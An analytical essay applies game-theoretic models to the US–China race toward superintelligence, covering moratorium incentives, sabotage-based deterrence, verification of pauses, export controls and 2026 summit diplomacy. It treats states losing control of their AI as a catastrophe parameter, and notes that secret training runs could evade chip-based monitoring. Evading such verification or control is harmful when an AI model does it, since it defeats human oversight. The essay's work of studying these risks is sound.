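Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe the contest between states as a prisoner's dilemma, in a short passage of a long paper about AI and the economy. Each state's security is

U = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

The rivalry coefficient, ψ, measures how much a state minds its rival's progress. Safety work slows capability development, so each state does as little of it as it can.

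Suppose a state gains 10 units of capability if it races and 6 if it is careful.

| ψ | Both careful | Both race | Race alone | Careful alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 1.5 | −3 | −5 | 1 | −9 |

Racing adds 4 to a state's own payoff whatever its rival does, and would do so even if ψ were zero, so rivalry doesn't cause the racing in this model. Rivalry only determines whether both states would be better off if both were careful. When ψ is below 1, both prefer racing together to being careful together. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only when ψ is above 1, which means that each state would rather both lost a unit of capability than both gained one.

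Catalini and colleagues argue that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk and misalignment a more distant one, and they leave misalignment out of their equation. Including it changes the result. If each state that races does expected damage *D* to both states, and ψ is 0.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *D* is between 1 and 4. When *D* is above 4, each state does better by being careful even if its rival races.

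### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, include the danger from the start. In their model, two states compete to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically useful work. A state that wins safely gets 1, and one that loses safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −*C*. A state's expected payoff is

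P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

Here *s* is the state's own level of safety and *s′* is its rival's. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1. One that races has a level of 0.85, which corresponds to a 15 per cent risk of disaster. Roussel and colleagues base this risk on surveys of AI researchers.

The next table applies their formulas to two equally capable states, with *W* set to 1 and speed mattering much more than luck. Under these assumptions, a state that races while the other pauses wins 82 per cent of the time.

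| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 | Stag hunt |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Pausing is always better |

When *C* is below about 1.6, racing is the only equilibrium. Between 1.6 and 8.9, either both states race or both pause. Above 8.9, a state should pause even if its rival races, because pausing cuts the risk of disaster from 15 per cent to about 12 per cent.

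In the middle range, the worse a disaster would be, the less a state needs to trust its rival before pausing. If *C* is 2, it should pause only if it thinks there is at least a 79 per cent chance that its rival will too. If *C* is 5, a 20 per cent chance is enough.

Pausing also becomes easier when losing matters less. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, the two thresholds drop to 0.8 and 5.9. They also drop when luck plays a larger part in the contest, so that a burst of speed improves a state's chances less. Roussel and colleagues describe this luck as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula somebody always wins.

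The pattern changes when one state has a clear lead. If the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both states make the same choice, both race when *C* is below about 1.4 and both pause when it is above 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races, because only the leader can be careful and still have a good chance of winning.

The model makes a moratorium look more attractive than a real one might be. It assumes that pausing removes all the danger and that one state still wins the full prize afterward. If the delay halved the value of a joint pause, *C* would have to be at least 3.6 instead of 1.6 for equal rivals to keep to it. The game also has only one round, so neither state can resume if the other cheats. Two of the paper's contributors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, but readers can check the algebra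 themselves.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments' estimate of *C* is rising. They cite open letters, polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the institutes that several countries set up afterwards. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The historian Niall Ferguson notes that the renamed American institute has a budget of only $10 million (Ferguson 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). Public concern has kept growing, but the model depends on what the people in charge believe.

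### Deterrence by sabotage

If neither state will pause, each might still be able to stop the other from winning. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (now Meta's AI chief), argues that a state that makes a bid for AI dominance can expect sabotage by its rivals, from covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to missile strikes on data centres. This threat should deter states from trying. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and argues that it already describes the position of the leading AI states.

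Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project only loosely resembles nuclear deterrence. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival's project succeeds. That makes sabotage a kind of preventive attack, which governments have rarely carried out against nuclear programmes.

| Requirement | Main criticism | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals detect the project in time | A lab can hide a training run or a better algorithm | The biggest projects need huge data centres and many staff, whom spies can target |
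| Both sides recognise the threshold for an attack | AI improves gradually, with no equivalent of a first nuclear test | Governments could name one, such as AI that does AI research without people |
| The threat to strike is credible and the strike would work | Copies of the model and the methods would survive | A delay of months may be enough, and attackers can strike again |
| Retaliation stays limited | Both countries have nuclear weapons | Covert sabotage is deniable, and the Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges without starting a war |

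The requirements are harder to meet together than separately. Suppose a bid for dominance is worth 100 if it succeeds and −20 if sabotage stops it. Sabotage then has to succeed more than 83 per cent of the time to deter the bid. A rival with a 90 per cent chance at each step of detecting the project, deciding to act and stopping it would succeed only 73 per cent of the time.

The threshold also affects whether the threat is believable. If a state would lose 60 from a rival's success and 30 from retaliation, an attack that is sure to work makes sense only if the state thinks the rival's project is more likely than not to succeed, and by the time it is that confident, it may be too late to stop the project.

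Recent wars give some support to the reply about retaliation. Ukraine destroyed Russian nuclear-capable bombers in 2025, and Russia answered with conventional weapons. But, as in Debs and Monteiro's theory of preventive war, a threat to attack visible projects also gives states a reason to hide and disperse them, which would make detection harder.

There is little public evidence that such deterrence is working now. Neither government has publicly named an AI capability that would trigger an attack. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026, which Ferguson quotes, describes a national strategy "to achieve global AI dominance", the sort of bid that is supposed to invite sabotage. American leaders may not expect an attack, or think the dangerous stage is still far off. As with nuclear deterrence, the absence of attacks doesn't show that the threat is working.

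Ferguson thinks China has good reason to fear American pre-emption and might respond by taking control of Taiwan's chip industry, perhaps by claiming the right to collect customs duties there instead of invading. Fear of losing the AI race would then lead to a crisis over chips, without an attack on any AI project. Ferguson gives no date or probability, so the forecast is hard to test.

### Could either side verify a slowdown?

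In June 2026 Anthropic said that a meaningful pause would require leading labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. It warned that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" (Goldstein 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). Labs use the same general-purpose equipment for permitted and forbidden work, and a lab that secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic also pointed out that the verification arrangements behind the INF Treaty took decades to build.

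Chips are the most promising thing to monitor. A few companies design the advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, so inspectors could in principle track where they go. Large data centres also use enough electricity to be hard to hide. Inspectors would find it much harder to tell from outside whether a data centre is training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

Better methods would also weaken a limit based on chips. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability fell by two thirds a year, a secret project that needs 90,000 chips today would need 10,000 in two years.

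Imperfect verification can still deter cheating. Suppose both states have agreed to pause, and a state that catches its rival cheating can resume in time to restore an equal race. With Roussel and colleagues' payoffs for equal rivals and *C* at 1, a state gains nothing by cheating if the chance of being caught is above 24 per cent. If a government sees no harm in losing control beyond losing the prize, so that *C* is zero, the chance has to be above 72 per cent. Assuming that the other state can resume in time is optimistic, because a few months of secret progress could be decisive.

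Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security also applies. Counting chips reveals fairly little, but inspecting training code could give a rival the methods it needs to catch up. Their theory therefore predicts that the two governments will agree more easily on counting chips than on opening their labs, though so far they have agreed to neither.

### Export controls and what they reveal

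Export controls are better evidence of what governments want than speeches are, because governments have to give something up to impose them. In 2022 the United States barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. A state with Catalini and colleagues' payoffs would impose such a ban if it hurt the rival enough. For example, if the ban reduces US capability by 2 units and China's by 5, it is worthwhile for the United States when ψ is above 0.4.

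China's responses have often looked like tit-for-tat. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, to the United States a day after Washington tightened its chip export controls. In September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, and ten days later China announced broad controls on rare earths. Both countries then backed down. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists a Chinese commitment to "effectively eliminate" the rare-earth controls, though China called its step a one-year suspension. The United States delayed the subsidiary rule until 10 November 2026, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*.

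This episode fits a repeated game much better than a single-round prisoner's dilemma. It shows that each side can hurt the other and accept a truce. But it concerned access to materials and technology, so it provides little evidence about whether either side would slow down its own AI.

Other decisions suggest that beating the rival isn't all that matters. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200 chip, much more powerful than the ones then permitted, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Supporters argued that this would keep China dependent on American technology, which a competitive state might want, but helping a rival for a modest payment is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing matters more than staying ahead. China discouraged companies from buying an earlier Nvidia chip in 2025, although they were short of computing power. It seems to have put independence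 from American suppliers above speed.

### What the two governments said and agreed

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and said that no other issue would be important if China got well ahead in AI (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, he proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security, and called for more transparency between them (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). The negotiators kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

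Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists an AI dialogue, with another exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House published almost the same wording but called the technology "super intelligence". Neither side promised to slow down. In November Bessent said the dialogue would include exchanges on how to test models before release.

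The agreement is a poor test of the race models because warnings about accidents can help two states whether they are racing or want to stop, and require little of either. Sarah Kreps, who co-wrote the study of attacks on nuclear programmes, told ABC News that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but their competition made aggressive joint action very difficult (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

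The day after Xi's visit, Trump rejected anything further. He said the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes", compared warnings about AI to "hoaxes" and ruled out cooperation because America was ahead: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). He later said working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies, according to KSL (*Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

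Roussel and colleagues' model suggests the opposite, that a clear lead should make a state more willing to pause. The model can still account for the refusal if Trump thinks *C* is very low, as his remark about hoaxes suggests. But inferring that payoff from his words and then using it to predict his policy does not test the model. The refusal also fits Kydd's model of arms races as tests of endurance.

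Chinese leaders sound more cooperative. Xi said in Washington that AI should remain "always under human control", and at the Shenzhen summit in November he again urged the two countries to coordinate on safety while Trump opposed global rules (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). In 2024 Xi and Biden had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But since 2017 China has also had an official plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

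Xi's appeals for restraint are weak evidence of whether China would pause. In both models, each state benefits when its rival slows down, whether or not it slows down too, so a state that plans to keep racing has as much reason to call for restraint as one that wants a deal. Goldstein suspects that China's interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to reduce the American advantage. Ferguson argues instead that China needs arms control now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. If Ferguson is right, China should be willing to offer inspections or a cap on its own computing power.

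### Are leaders confirming the model or following it?

When officials say they must race because China will, they seem to confirm the race models. They may have weighed the incentives and reached the theorists' conclusion on their own. But they may also have taken the idea of a race from the theory, or they may want rapid development for other reasons and use the race to justify it.

Leaders who believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma could bring about the race it predicts. With *C* at 5 in Roussel and colleagues' example, both states would be better off if both paused, but a leader should race if they think the other state is less than 20 per cent likely to pause. A leader who has learned to see the contest as a prisoner's dilemma will put that chance close to zero, and so will race. The rival then sees the race it feared and joins in, as Plous thought the superpowers had done.

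There is some evidence that warnings about China are convenient for the people who make them. In May 2026, according to Ferguson, Trump postponed an order creating a voluntary review of new models and said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a weaker version on 2 June. He has also used similar warnings against people who want to restrict data centres. A political fund backed by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that AI rules would help China, and both backers stand to gain from lighter regulation. The fear of China may be sincere, but these people would have reason to express it even if they didn't feel it.

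Private records could help separate these explanations. If officials asked intelligence agencies whether China would accept a verified pause, and changed their plans because of the answer, that would support the model as a description of how they reasoned. If they chose rapid development first and cited China later to defend it, the race would look more like a justification. If they never considered whether China might stop, that would suggest they took the race for granted.

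Outsiders will probably not see such records for years, but they can watch how each government responds when the other changes policy. Bessent and Trump gave different reasons, which imply different responses. China has not publicly offered to stop under inspection. Such an offer should change American policy if the United States is racing only because China won't pause, but it should make no difference if Trump thinks the danger is a hoax or that a leader should never cooperate.
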